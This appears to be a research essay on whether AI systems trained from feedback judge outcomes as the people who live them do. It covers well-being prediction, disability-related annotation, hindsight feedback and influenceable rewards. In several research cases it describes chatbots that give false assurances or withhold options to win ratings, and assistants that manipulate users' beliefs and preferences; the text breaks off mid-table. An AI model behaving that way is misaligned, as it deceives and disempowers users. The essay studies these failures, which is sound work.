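Suppose a woman whose colostomy has been reversed gives life with a colostomy a low rating. She might misremember it, she might never have adapted to it, or she might remember it accurately and still badly want to avoid another. A survey of separate groups after the reversal would record the same low rating in all three cases. If she misremembers, a value learner should rely on what she reported at the time. If she never adapted, her rating is good evidence about temporary colostomies but poor evidence about permanent ones. If she remembers accurately, neither her earlier report nor her later one needs correcting.

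Memory can strongly affect how people judge a change in their health. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* compared the change in older hospital patients' ratings over time with the change the patients perceived. The two differed by an average of 0.363 on the scale used for QALYs. After an adjustment for faulty recall, the average difference was only 0.021, and the number of patients with a difference large enough to matter fell from 84 to 8. When a developer asks people to look back on an outcome, their answers may therefore reflect how they remember it more than what it was like.

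A report from before the outcome also lets researchers measure the woman's own error. If she predicted a rating of 40 and then gave 70, the 30-point difference is her mistake, not a difference between her and another patient. The dialysis study didn't measure this. An early report also records what she cared about before her circumstances changed it. If at first she wanted above all to go on swimming, and later says that swimming doesn't matter, a researcher can ask her what changed her mind.

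Scale recalibration can still distort repeated reports, and the woman's life may improve for reasons unrelated to the colostomy, which only a comparison with other people would reveal. Many outcomes also have no "after", because the person never recovers or never stops being a parent.

One person's reports can also conflict even when all of them are accurate. The woman may have predicted her life with a colostomy correctly, described it accurately at the time and remembered it well, yet wanted different things before, during and after it. Asking her more questions would not show which of those preferences should guide advice to her, because that depends on how much weight her self at each of those times deserves.

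## Do present AI systems judge lives as outsiders do?

No language model has had kidney failure or emigrated, so in one sense every model is an outsider. But models learn from text that includes both diaries by people on dialysis and comments by people who dread it, so a model could in principle reproduce either view. Researchers can test which view a model reproduces by comparing its answers with those of people who have lived an outcome and people who have only imagined it.

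### Predicting how satisfied people are

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested four models on 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The researchers gave each model a description of a person, including age, country, income, education, employment, health and sense of freedom, and asked it to predict how satisfied that person was with life, on a scale up to 10. The respondents had rated their own lives, so the models were predicting the judgments of people living the lives described.

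On average, the predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points, depending on the model. A simple regression, which adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each characteristic, was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the answers of four-fifths of the sample, while the models got none of those answers. Still, the worst model's extra error of 0.43 points is about as large as the effect of losing a job or getting married.

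People in the survey rated their lives at 7.0 on average, and the models' average predictions ranged from 6.0 to 7.3, so the models did not generally predict low satisfaction. But all four models overestimated how much less satisfied unemployed people and people in poor health were than otherwise similar people.

This resembles the mistake that healthy people made about dialysis, but it may not have the same cause. The survey questioned each person only once, so it doesn't show how long anyone had been ill or how satisfied they were before, and it can't show whether the models neglected adaptation. It also asked people to rate their own health, not which illnesses they had. A man who has got used to his lung disease may call his health good, and the model would receive only that rating. The models therefore exaggerated how much feeling unwell lowers satisfaction, whereas outsiders in health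 research exaggerate the harm of a condition described to them.

The models also made errors that have little to do with adaptation. Three of the four overestimated the benefit of education, and all four gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom. If something like the focusing illusion were the cause, we would expect the models to overestimate the effect of income too, since the description mentioned it.

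Pataranutaporn and colleagues suggest instead that models rely on associations in language, and that much of their training text comes from rich countries. People there often write about education as a mark of success and unemployment as a psychological disaster. Similarly, if healthy people write much of the text about being ill, a model could pick up their error without making any forecast of its own.

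### Can a sentence in the prompt correct the error?

If a model lacks a fact about how people feel, a developer might supply it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tried this with a different error. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the four models, had overestimated life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, so the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions. Claude's predictions for the four countries moved closer to the survey results but remained too high. Its predictions for other countries also changed, including some in Latin America, which the sentence didn't mention.

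The sentence contained nothing about health or adaptation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a similar sentence would correct the penalty for poor health. But it does suggest a risk that a developer who tells a model that people often adapt to paralysis will also raise its predictions for people with chronic pain or depression, which people adapt to much less.

Another experiment in the same study makes this risk seem more likely. The researchers gave the models invented research papers reporting, for instance, that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They then asked about activities that the papers hadn't covered but whose wording fell between the two, such as befriending creatures that speak in riddles. In three of the four models, predictions changed gradually as the wording moved from one finding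 to the other. Claude's changed less, and the change wasn't statistically significant. Similar wording is a poor reason to extend a finding from one illness to another, because descriptions of two conditions can share most of their words even if people adapt to only one of them.

### Do newer models make the same errors?

The other three models were GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. None of the four was among the strongest available when the study appeared, and all are now old. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, ran a similar test in September 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. These models, again mostly smaller and cheaper ones, predicted the life satisfaction of 93,901 people in 66 countries.

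The newer models' predictions still varied too little from person to person. Among people with similar incomes, the spread of predicted satisfaction was 24% to 60% narrower than the real one. We should expect some narrowing from any method that makes one best guess per person. If two women have the same description but one is content and the other miserable, the best guess for both is somewhere in the middle. Powdthavee found that simple regressions narrowed the spread too. But a developer who used such predictions in place of a survey would miss many of the people who are doing very badly.

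All six models also slightly exaggerated the effect of income. Each step up a ten-step income ladder was associated with 0.22 more points of satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions. The older models had understated the effect of income, but the earlier study compared people who were alike in health, employment and other respects, so the two results don't show that models have switched from understating the effect to exaggerating it.

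Powdthavee left people's ratings of their own health out of the descriptions, so the study can't show whether newer models still exaggerate the harm of poor health. It reports how much satisfaction varied among unemployed people, but not how much unemployment lowered the satisfaction the models predicted.

A researcher could adapt one of its experiments to find out. Powdthavee took 2,000 of the descriptions and varied only the person's income across all ten levels. Claude Sonnet 5 raised its prediction by 0.15 points for each step up in income. The researcher could instead vary only whether the person is disabled and for how long. A model that took account of adaptation should predict a smaller loss three years after a moderate disability began than in the first year. The researcher could then compare the model's answers with surveys that have followed the same people for years.

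### Choosing between two life stories

Models seem to do much better at predicting what people think of lives they have only read about. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story was a few paragraphs long and covered work, family, friendships and death. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Participants made nearly 30,000 choices, and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's leading model, chose between the same pairs.

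Two people who saw the same pair of stories chose the same one 61% of the time (a correlation of 0.22). GPT-5.4 agreed with a person roughly 66% of the time when it answered at once (0.33) and roughly 68% when it reasoned first (0.36). Its choice was therefore a better guide to which life a stranger would choose than another stranger's choice was.

A model can predict people's choices better than a person does just by reliably giving the popular answer, so doing better doesn't mean that it understands people better than they understand one another. Suppose 71% of people choose story A. If we always predict A, we will be right 71% of the time. If we predict one person's choice from another's, we will be right about 59% of the time, because we are right only when both choose the same story.

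People were also inconsistent, making the same choice only 74% of the time when they saw the same pair again four weeks later. Abdel Haq and colleagues separated this inconsistency from real differences in taste and estimated that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

GPT-5.4 was less good at matching how people trade one thing for another. When it answered immediately, its choices placed about 45% more value on a longer life, relative to income, than people's choices did, though that difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, its choices placed more than twice as much value on a longer life as people's did. A sentence saying that the person had been in good health also affected the model's choices much more than people's, but the estimate for people was too imprecise to show whether the model gives health too much weight.

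The participants' judgments were hypothetical. Each story ended with the person's death, so nobody could have judged the whole life from experience. The study therefore shows that GPT-5.4 is good at reproducing what people think of lives they have read about, but it doesn't show how people living such lives would rate them. If most Americans overestimate how bad it is to live with a chronic illness, a model that identifies the majority's preference will reproduce that mistake. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model recovers people's real preferences or copies biases that look like preferences.

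This matters for training because developers sometimes replace annotators with a model. By this evidence, a good model would choose much as the annotators do, but more consistently. Using a model saves money, but like hiring more annotators, it doesn't remove the errors that most annotators share.

The two kinds of study don't together show that models predict outsiders better than insiders, because they used different models and tasks and compared the models with different things. A fairer test would give one model the account of dialysis that Riis and colleagues used and ask what mood a person living that life would report. Patients' and healthy people's estimates were far apart, so an answer close to either would be informative. But a model may have learned the published results from its training text, so the researcher would need a new condition with unpublished results.

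### Rating remarks about disabled people

Many AI systems learn from labels on things much smaller than whole lives. Social media companies, for example, use annotators' judgments to train software that finds abusive posts. Being the target of such a post is also an outcome that only some annotators have lived.

For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2025) collected 175 *ableist* comments, which express prejudice against disabled people, and 25 other comments. They asked 130 disabled people and 60 non-disabled people to rate a selection of the comments from 1 to 10 for toxicity and for ableism. Four language models rated all 200 comments on both. Three toxicity classifiers, which are programs that score text for abuse, rated only toxicity.

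| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini Flash | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| OpenAI classifier | 4.03 | – | – |
| Microsoft Azure classifier | 3.39 | – | – |
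| Google Perspective classifier | 3.34 | – | – |

The classifiers gave the comments much lower toxicity scores than disabled people did, and lower scores than non-disabled people did too. Part of this gap may come from the scale. Perspective, for example, estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic rather than how toxic it is. But the classifiers also ranked the comments differently than disabled people did, and a difference in scale alone would not cause that.

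Only Gemini clearly resembled an outsider on both questions. Claude rated both ableist and harmless comments as more ableist than disabled people did. One harmless comment pointed out that a certain word is a slur against people with dwarfism. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Claude rated it 6.6 and Llama 6.0. Software that made this mistake could remove disabled people's complaints about abuse.

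The biggest gaps were for remarks meant kindly. Disabled people gave a toxicity rating of 9.67 to a comment saying autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Disabled people rated a compliment on a blind person's fashion sense 8.40, while Gemini rated it 2.60.

In health surveys, outsiders usually rate a disability as worse than insiders do, but here they rate a remark about disability as less bad than insiders do. The two results may well be consistent. Someone who believes that life with a disability must be terrible will see nothing wrong in calling a disabled person brave for getting through the day. To a disabled person who thinks her life is fine, the same words suggest that it isn't.

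The way the researchers collected the comments may have widened the gap. They searched for remarks that disabled people had publicly called offensive or ableist, so other disabled people were likely to agree. A search for remarks that non-disabled people had reported might have found some that disabled people didn't mind.

A model can also give the right score without identifying why a comment is wrong. One comment was that a blind person can't have migraines that light makes worse. Claude's explanation was that this showed a misunderstanding of disability. A disabled participant explained that many people who are legally blind have some sight, and that sight isn't the only cause of such headaches. Her explanation, unlike Claude's, would help someone judge other comments about blindness.

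### When outsiders see more harm

Other research on labels also finds a gap between people with and without experience, but not always in the same direction. In *Lived Experience Matters* (Giorgi, Bellew and colleagues, 2023), 565 online workers judged whether Reddit comments about drugs contained stigmatising language. Workers who had used drugs in the previous month labelled more comments as stigmatising than workers who had not. So did workers who knew someone in treatment for addiction, though their experience is closer to a carer's than to a patient's.

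Giorgi and colleagues removed 165 of these workers who had labelled at least 95% of the comments they rated as stigmatising, because their labels unbalanced the data. Most of the 165 said they used drugs. The researchers thought the labels were probably sincere, because the workers had passed an attention check and the pattern was unrelated to age, gender or race. Even after the removal, a model trained to imitate the remaining workers predicted that a jury would find more stigma if more of its members used drugs.

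Careless answering could explain part of the original gap. A worker who says yes to everything will report knowing someone in treatment and will also label every comment stigmatising. The absence of a pattern by gender or race doesn't rule this out, because those aren't yes-or-no questions. From the labels alone, a developer can't tell whether removing such workers removes careless people or the people who notice the most harm.

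In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) matched annotators to posts more carefully. Their dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. For each post, they aimed for three annotators who belonged to the group and three who did not, and asked all of them whether the post would be toxic to the group. The two sides disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

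Outsiders labelled more posts as toxic overall than group members did. In posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, they especially often saw harm that group members did not. In posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm. For example, they accepted a statement about keeping "them" from coming here in the first place, which Asian annotators thought toxic. But they also objected to a claim that all Asians love kung fu films, which Asian annotators thought harmless. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

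The 27.5% figure probably overstates the effect of membership, because annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so two panels drawn from the same group would also have disagreed about some posts. But members and others rated posts differently too consistently for the differences to be due to chance.

Training can reduce the gap. Suvarna and colleagues argue that group members' labels should be the standard for toxicity. Before training on their dataset, a small Llama model labelled 64.3% of the test posts correctly. After training, it labelled 75.2% correctly, compared with 69.7% for a much more capable general model from OpenAI at the time. When a model judges remarks as an outsider would, the cause may therefore be the labels it learned from more than a limit on what models can learn.

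### When disabled people disagree with one another

Developers who want insiders' judgments have to decide what to do when insiders disagree. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), 110 disabled people marked ableist phrases in short stories about someone with a disability like theirs. Their agreement ranged from 0.18 to 0.40, depending on the disability, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

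The researchers combined these people's comments into one set of notes for each story and had GPT-4o write another. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets, believing both came from AI. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, but 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the notes by disabled people.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o knows more about ableism than disabled people do. Participants praised its consistency and accessible style, and the researchers had compiled the human notes from many people's remarks, with some drafting help from GPT-4o. Participants also valued the emotional depth and cultural knowledge in the human notes. But the result creates a problem for developers who ask insiders which of two answers is better, as in RLHF. Insiders may choose an answer because it is better written, even when the two differ in what they say about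 disability.

Disabled annotators have also disagreed about the answers that AI systems give. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how three language models answered 175 requests related to disability, such as how a blind person can cook an egg. Each answer went to two of four annotators with experience of disability, who disagreed about whether it was harmful in 27.2% of cases. Their agreement was barely better than chance on whether an answer showed pity, but much better on whether it was physically dangerous, as advice to touch the hot pan would be.

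Each annotator also rated requests close to their own disability as the most harmful. The ratings alone can't show whether annotators were noticing harms that others missed or exaggerating harms they personally feared.

The four annotators had experience of limited mobility, low vision, mental illness and neurodiversity, which covers conditions such as autism and ADHD. The test also covered hearing and speech, but Kim and colleagues don't list deafness among the annotators' experiences. If none of them was deaf, these four disabled people judged answers to deaf users as outsiders. When two annotators disagreed, a fifth person whom the researchers had chosen for skill at finding faults in AI systems made the decision. That may be a sensible way to finish a dataset, but it means experience of disability did not settle the hardest cases.

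### Is belonging to a group the same as having lived an outcome?

All of these studies use membership of a group as a sign of experience. This works well for some questions. Most wheelchair users, for example, know what it is like when a stranger talks to the person pushing the chair instead of to them. But a man who became disabled last month belongs to the same group as a woman who has been disabled for thirty years, and perhaps neither knows anything about the operation or job a chatbot's user is asking about.

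The best-known argument for giving special weight to members of disadvantaged groups comes from *standpoint epistemology*, a theory of knowledge that feminist philosophers developed. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply the theory to AI and describe its three main claims. The first is that what people can know depends on their history and social situation. The second is that people achieve a standpoint by thinking critically with others about the oppression a group faces, and by resisting it. The third is that people who have achieved a standpoint often know more about certain subjects than those who have not.

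On this theory, experience can give people concepts and habits of attention as well as memories. A woman who has spent years discussing disability with other disabled people may recognise at once that a compliment is patronising, while someone without that experience notices only that it is friendly. This would help to explain why the language models in Phutane and colleagues' study missed so much of the harm in well-meant remarks.

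People don't gain a standpoint just by belonging to a group, because a standpoint takes work to achieve. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn developers against treating every member as an expert on the group's oppression, which can make developers falsely confident that they have included the right people. Someone outside the group can also share its standpoint by taking part in its discussions and struggles. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders, experts and advocacy groups in addition to recruiting more annotators from the group.

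That recommendation has a drawback, because people who lead an advocacy group may understand discrimination very well and still be unusual in how they feel about their own lives. A disabled man who never thinks about disability politics might judge ableist remarks poorly, but his report of whether his days are pleasant is as reliable as any activist's. Standpoint epistemology is mainly a theory about knowledge of oppression, so it gives much less reason to prefer an activist's account of what life is like after an operation.

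A simple rule of deferring to insiders is hard to follow when they disagree. If disabled annotators differ over whether an answer shows pity, for example, a developer can't defer to all of them. Standpoint epistemology offers a way to choose between them, by favoring those who have thought about the issue with others. But the developer then has to judge who has achieved the standpoint, and may be tempted to choose people who already share the developer's opinions.

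The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises deference more generally. He accepts that social position affects what people know, but objects to habitually deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. Those present are usually there through education, money or luck. The people who suffer most from an injustice are more likely to be in prison, out of work or without internet access, and deferring to those present does little to help them. Táíwò also denies that suffering reliably teaches people anything, and thinks deference can let everyone else avoid responsibility for working out what is true and what to do about it.

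The annotation studies are open to Táíwò's criticism because they recruited people through online platforms, which excludes anyone who can't use a computer or is too ill to take on paid tasks. Smith and colleagues also required the disabled people who judged their stories to have a university degree and some training or coursework in diversity or disability. A standpoint theorist could defend the training requirement, since people who have studied ableism may be better at recognising it. But the requirements also excluded people such as those who left school early, so the participants may have been good at spotting ableism in a story without being representative of disabled people's views.

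Developers still have reason to look for insiders rather than go back to outsiders, because people in different situations have seen different things. This claim is weaker than standpoint epistemology and doesn't require anyone to defer to a whole group, but developers do need to find out what each annotator has seen. For the man considering an operation, knowing that an annotator had the same operation four years ago would be more useful than knowing that she is disabled.

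Developers can also ask annotators for their reasons, as Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend. If one annotator rejects an answer because the exercises it suggests are impossible with a stoma bag, a developer can check that claim and, if it is true, keep the objection even if five other annotators liked the answer. If the annotator's only reason is that disabled people would hate the answer, the developer still needs to find out how the annotator knows.

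## Does feedback given after the outcome train better AI systems?

A developer who wants judgments from people who have lived an outcome can search for annotators who already have, or wait for users to live it. In the second case, the man who asked a chatbot about his operation makes his choice, lives with it for a year and then rates the advice. Hindsight feedback is attractive because he no longer has to imagine the outcome. But a year is a long time to wait for one rating, and it would be unethical to give thousands of people bad medical advice to learn which advice they regret. Some researchers have therefore tried simulating the outcome.

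### Showing raters what happened next

One way of doing this is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which Liang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *RLHS* (2025). They trained small language models as shop assistants. In a typical case, a customer is choosing between three televisions and needs one with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. The chatbot has a list of features and prices that the customer can't see. Each round of training has four steps:

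1. The customer asks which sets have 8K resolution, and the chatbot gives advice.
2. The customer buys one of the sets or leaves without buying.
3. A *world model*, a second language model that simulates what happens next, reveals whether the set has 8K resolution.
4. A judge who knows both the conversation and the result compares this shop's service with another's and picks the better one.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. The two methods are the same after the fourth step, and both use about 10,000 such comparisons to adjust the chatbot.

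In one test, TV A cost $1,860 and TV C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. TV B cost $1,010, but the chatbot's list didn't give its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as the cheapest 8K TV, and the simulated customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

Liang and colleagues score each visit by how well it served the customer. Leaving without buying scores 0, and buying a set that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a set that has the feature scores the price of the cheapest suitable set divided by the price paid. If B is unsuitable, buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

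### Why raising false hopes stops paying

A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the customer expects. *Foresight value* is how good the outcome will be on average if the customer's beliefs are right. *Hindsight value* is how good it will be on average according to the world model. In simplified form:

Foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s)

Hindsight value = sum of p(s) × U(s)

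Here s is a possible state of the world, such as B having 8K resolution, and U(s) is how well the purchase would serve the customer in that state. b(s) is the probability the customer assigns to s after talking to the chatbot, and p(s) is the probability assigned by a world model that is never given the conversation.

Suppose there is an even chance that B has 8K resolution. Buying B scores 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so the average is 0. Buying C scores 1 if B lacks 8K resolution and 0.70 (1,010/1,438) if B has it, so the average is 0.85. But if the chatbot assures the customer that B has 8K resolution, and the customer becomes 95% sure of it, the average score for buying B seems to be 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

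| Advice | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|
| "C has 8K, and I can't tell about B" | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| "B has 8K and is the cheapest" | 0.90 | 0 |

Training on foresight value favours the false assurance because the chatbot's words can change b(s). They can't change p(s), so training on hindsight value favours the honest answer.

The results of the simulated training fit this account. After Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, on immediate ratings, its average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But its customers' average score was −0.71, which is worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight training instead, the average rating fell to 0.41, but the customers' score rose to 0.18.

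Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's mistakes do limited harm because the chatbot can't exploit them by misleading the customer. When they used the chatbot's own small model as the world model, the customers' score was still 0.12. Their argument holds for what a chatbot tells people about an outcome, but not for which outcome it steers them towards. If a world model wrongly portrays life on dialysis as miserable, judges will mark down every answer that leads to dialysis, and the chatbot will learn to steer people away from it.

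That mistake is realistic. The language models that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested exaggerated how much less satisfied people in poor health are. A simulated report from a patient a year after an operation could therefore describe what an outsider would predict rather than what patients experience, and a judge who relied on it would gain no hindsight.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

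Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, both based on Llama 3 8B, on 200 people recruited online in the United States. Each person used one of the chatbots for one of ten shopping tasks and was told to insist on a particular feature. Participants could ask about the feature and the price before deciding whether to buy, and then rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which the researchers used as a measure of regret.

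| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |
| How well the visit served the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer who had collected only the first rating would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. Liang and colleagues found that customers who were more satisfied with the second chatbot at first also tended to be better served by the visit, but they found no significant relation between the two for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings.

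The benefits also extended beyond shopping. A Llama 3 8B model hindsight-trained only on shopping conversations scored an average of 50% on a set of tests for made-up information, compared with 44% before the training and 43% after ordinary RLHF. Learning not to invent television features may make a model less likely to make things up in general.

These models are small, and far more capable ones have since replaced them. A larger language model, not the people in the study, played the customer, the world model and the judge during training. Liang and colleagues compared its choices with people's in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. That supports using it to judge shopping decisions, but it is little evidence that a language model can stand in for someone judging a year of illness.

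The kind of hindsight the experiment tested is a more important limitation. Participants spent about five minutes in the session and were told what to want. Buyers then learned a fact about a product. A healthy person's mistake about dialysis is different, because Riis and colleagues found that it can persist even after a full and fair description of the treatment. The experiment is good evidence that ratings improve when people find out whether advice was true, but it didn't test whether ratings improve when people have lived with the result.

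### What one outcome leaves out

Hindsight training sometimes produced a chatbot that withheld information. In one example, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Models A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot described A as the only suitable one, so the customer bought it and paid $180 too much.

The customer might well have rated that advice highly, since they had a dishwasher with adjustable racks and no reason to complain. In this version of the method, which Liang and colleagues call *partial hindsight*, buyers learn only about the product they bought. In a fuller version, *oracle hindsight*, they learn about all the options.

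People who rate advice about how to live can't see how the alternatives would have turned out. A man who has an operation learns what life is like afterwards, but not how he would have felt after four more years in his old condition. If he is content, he will probably approve of the advice, even if he would have been happier without surgery. Training a chatbot on such ratings would give it an incentive to recommend acceptable outcomes without mentioning better ones. To detect such a loss, a developer would have to compare the man's report with reports from similar people who declined the operation.

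The timing of the rating also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach the full value of an outcome as the rater sees more of it. What the rater hasn't yet seen can alter a comparison between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

In this formula, γ is how much each period counts relative to the one before, N is how many periods the rater has seen after the first, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest values a period can have. If each year counts 90% as much as the year before, then 90% of the total weight lies after the first year and 35% still lies after the tenth. An emigrant who rates the move after a year is therefore still mostly guessing how good it will be, unlike a shopper who learns all at once whether a television has 8K resolution.

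### Rewards from results instead of opinions

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue more broadly for learning from results. They say that if people judge an AI system's plans before anyone has tried them, the system can't discover plans whose value its judges don't recognise. They want *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of the system's actions. For example, they think someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

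Some grounded rewards would be measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, a system might track heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and use the user's reports of satisfaction to adjust how much each counts. Measurements like these have an advantage over an annotator's ratings because flattery can't influence them. But someone still has to decide whether a measurement matters, and the proposal bases that decision on the user's later satisfaction.

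Silver and Sutton's argument is strongest for outcomes like the taste of a cake or the pain of a headache. The person who ate the cake knows best how it tasted and can report it within minutes, and eating it doesn't change their idea of a good cake. A user's verdict on a year of daily conversations with an AI system is harder to trust, because the conversations may have changed the standards the user judges them by.

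### When the system shapes its own judge

The main objection to hindsight feedback is that an AI system can change the preferences people use to judge the outcome. Liang and colleagues' equations assume that those preferences stay fixed, however long the person waits. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one of its examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Encouraging her to eat well is difficult and annoys her, while soothing her worries about her health makes her content, so the assistant learns to soothe her. Alice eats badly, feels no guilt and gives the assistant the top rating.

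Her rating is sincere, and she has lived the outcome. The Alice who asked for help would have been horrified.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of something similar in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The researchers call a conversation potentially disempowering if it could lead a user to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their own values. Another copy of Claude graded each conversation on four levels, from none to severe.

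Severe cases were rare, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But moderate or severe cases occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk is therefore higher in personal advice, where developers most need to know how things turned out.

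The grades are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% came within one level of a human's grade. But the scale has only four levels, so a program that graded every conversation "mild" would come within one level of every human grade except "severe".

### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of these conversations overall, and to a higher share of the potentially disempowering ones, whether the risk was to their beliefs, their value judgments or their actions.

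The pattern changed when there were signs that the danger had become real. Approval was well below average when users seemed to have adopted a value judgment that wasn't theirs or acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them. But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. These users had accepted conspiracy theories, for example, and some had ended relationships or confronted people because of them. Most expressed no regret.

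The first part of this pattern is less striking than it looks. Sharma and colleagues identified many of the harmful actions by the regret that users expressed, so the low approval is partly a result of how they chose the conversations. Someone who sent Claude's message and was pleased with it would rarely have counted as a case. People who regretted the message but never returned to the chat wouldn't have counted either.

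Timing may also explain part of the above-average approval of potentially disempowering conversations. Approval of all rated conversations rose from about 76% to 84% over the period, while potentially disempowering conversations became more common. A disproportionate share of them therefore came from months when approval was higher overall, so they would have scored somewhat above the average for the whole period even if users had liked them no better than other conversations in the same month.

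The result for false beliefs is harder to explain away and matters most for hindsight feedback. A developer who waited for users to act on Claude's advice before asking for a rating would have caught many of the regretted messages but recorded the conspiracy theories as successes. Hindsight corrects a false belief only if something exposes it, as the arrival of the wrong television does. Someone who believes that his neighbours are spying on him may find what looks like new evidence every day.

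Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering answers. They wrote 360 conversations that invited such answers, had Claude produce 32 replies to each, and used a preference model, which scores answers as a reward model does, to pick the best. Picking from more replies made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. So although users seemed to prefer these answers, the preference model neither favored nor penalized them much.

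Some of the preference model's choices look defensible. In one conversation, a parent whose three-year-old is screaming because the television is off asks whether to give in. Both replies advise holding firm, but the model gave a higher score to the one with plain instructions than to the one that adds that the parent knows the child best. Sharma and colleagues count the higher-scored reply as disempowering, but a parent in that situation may want instructions and be glad of them later. They acknowledge that users' approval could reflect a real wish to defer. If it does, some of what they measured as disempowerment was good advice in a firm tone.

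### A worked example with two Bobs

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to study whose approval a system should seek when its actions can change the person. Reinforcement learning usually scores each action with a single reward function, but in their model the reward function depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In the paper's main example, a system repeatedly decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he changes back if the system stops. Bob scores the same actions differently depending on whether he is a conspiracy theorist at the time.

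| Action | Score from Bob as he was | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Suppose the system makes this decision three times. If it never shows Bob the theories, he doesn't change and gives 10 each time. If it always shows them, he gives −100 the first time, because he hasn't changed yet, and 100 each of the next two times.

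| Policy | Bob scores each round as it happens | The original Bob scores all three | The final Bob scores all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never show them | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Always show them | 100 | −300 | 300 |

Adding up Bob's satisfaction round by round favours converting him, and asking him at the end favours it even more. Only the original Bob objects to the conversion, and he no longer exists when the question is asked at the end. With only two rounds, the round-by-round total would favour leaving him alone, by 20 to 0. A system that plans further ahead gains more from changing people, because it has longer to collect approval from the person it has created.

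Asking the final Bob corresponds to hindsight feedback. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF close to the same objective, because annotators rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. RLHF can still be called foresight feedback, because annotators have to predict the answer's consequences.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a system, each with a different version of the person as the judge. For each objective, they find a case where it goes wrong.

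| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
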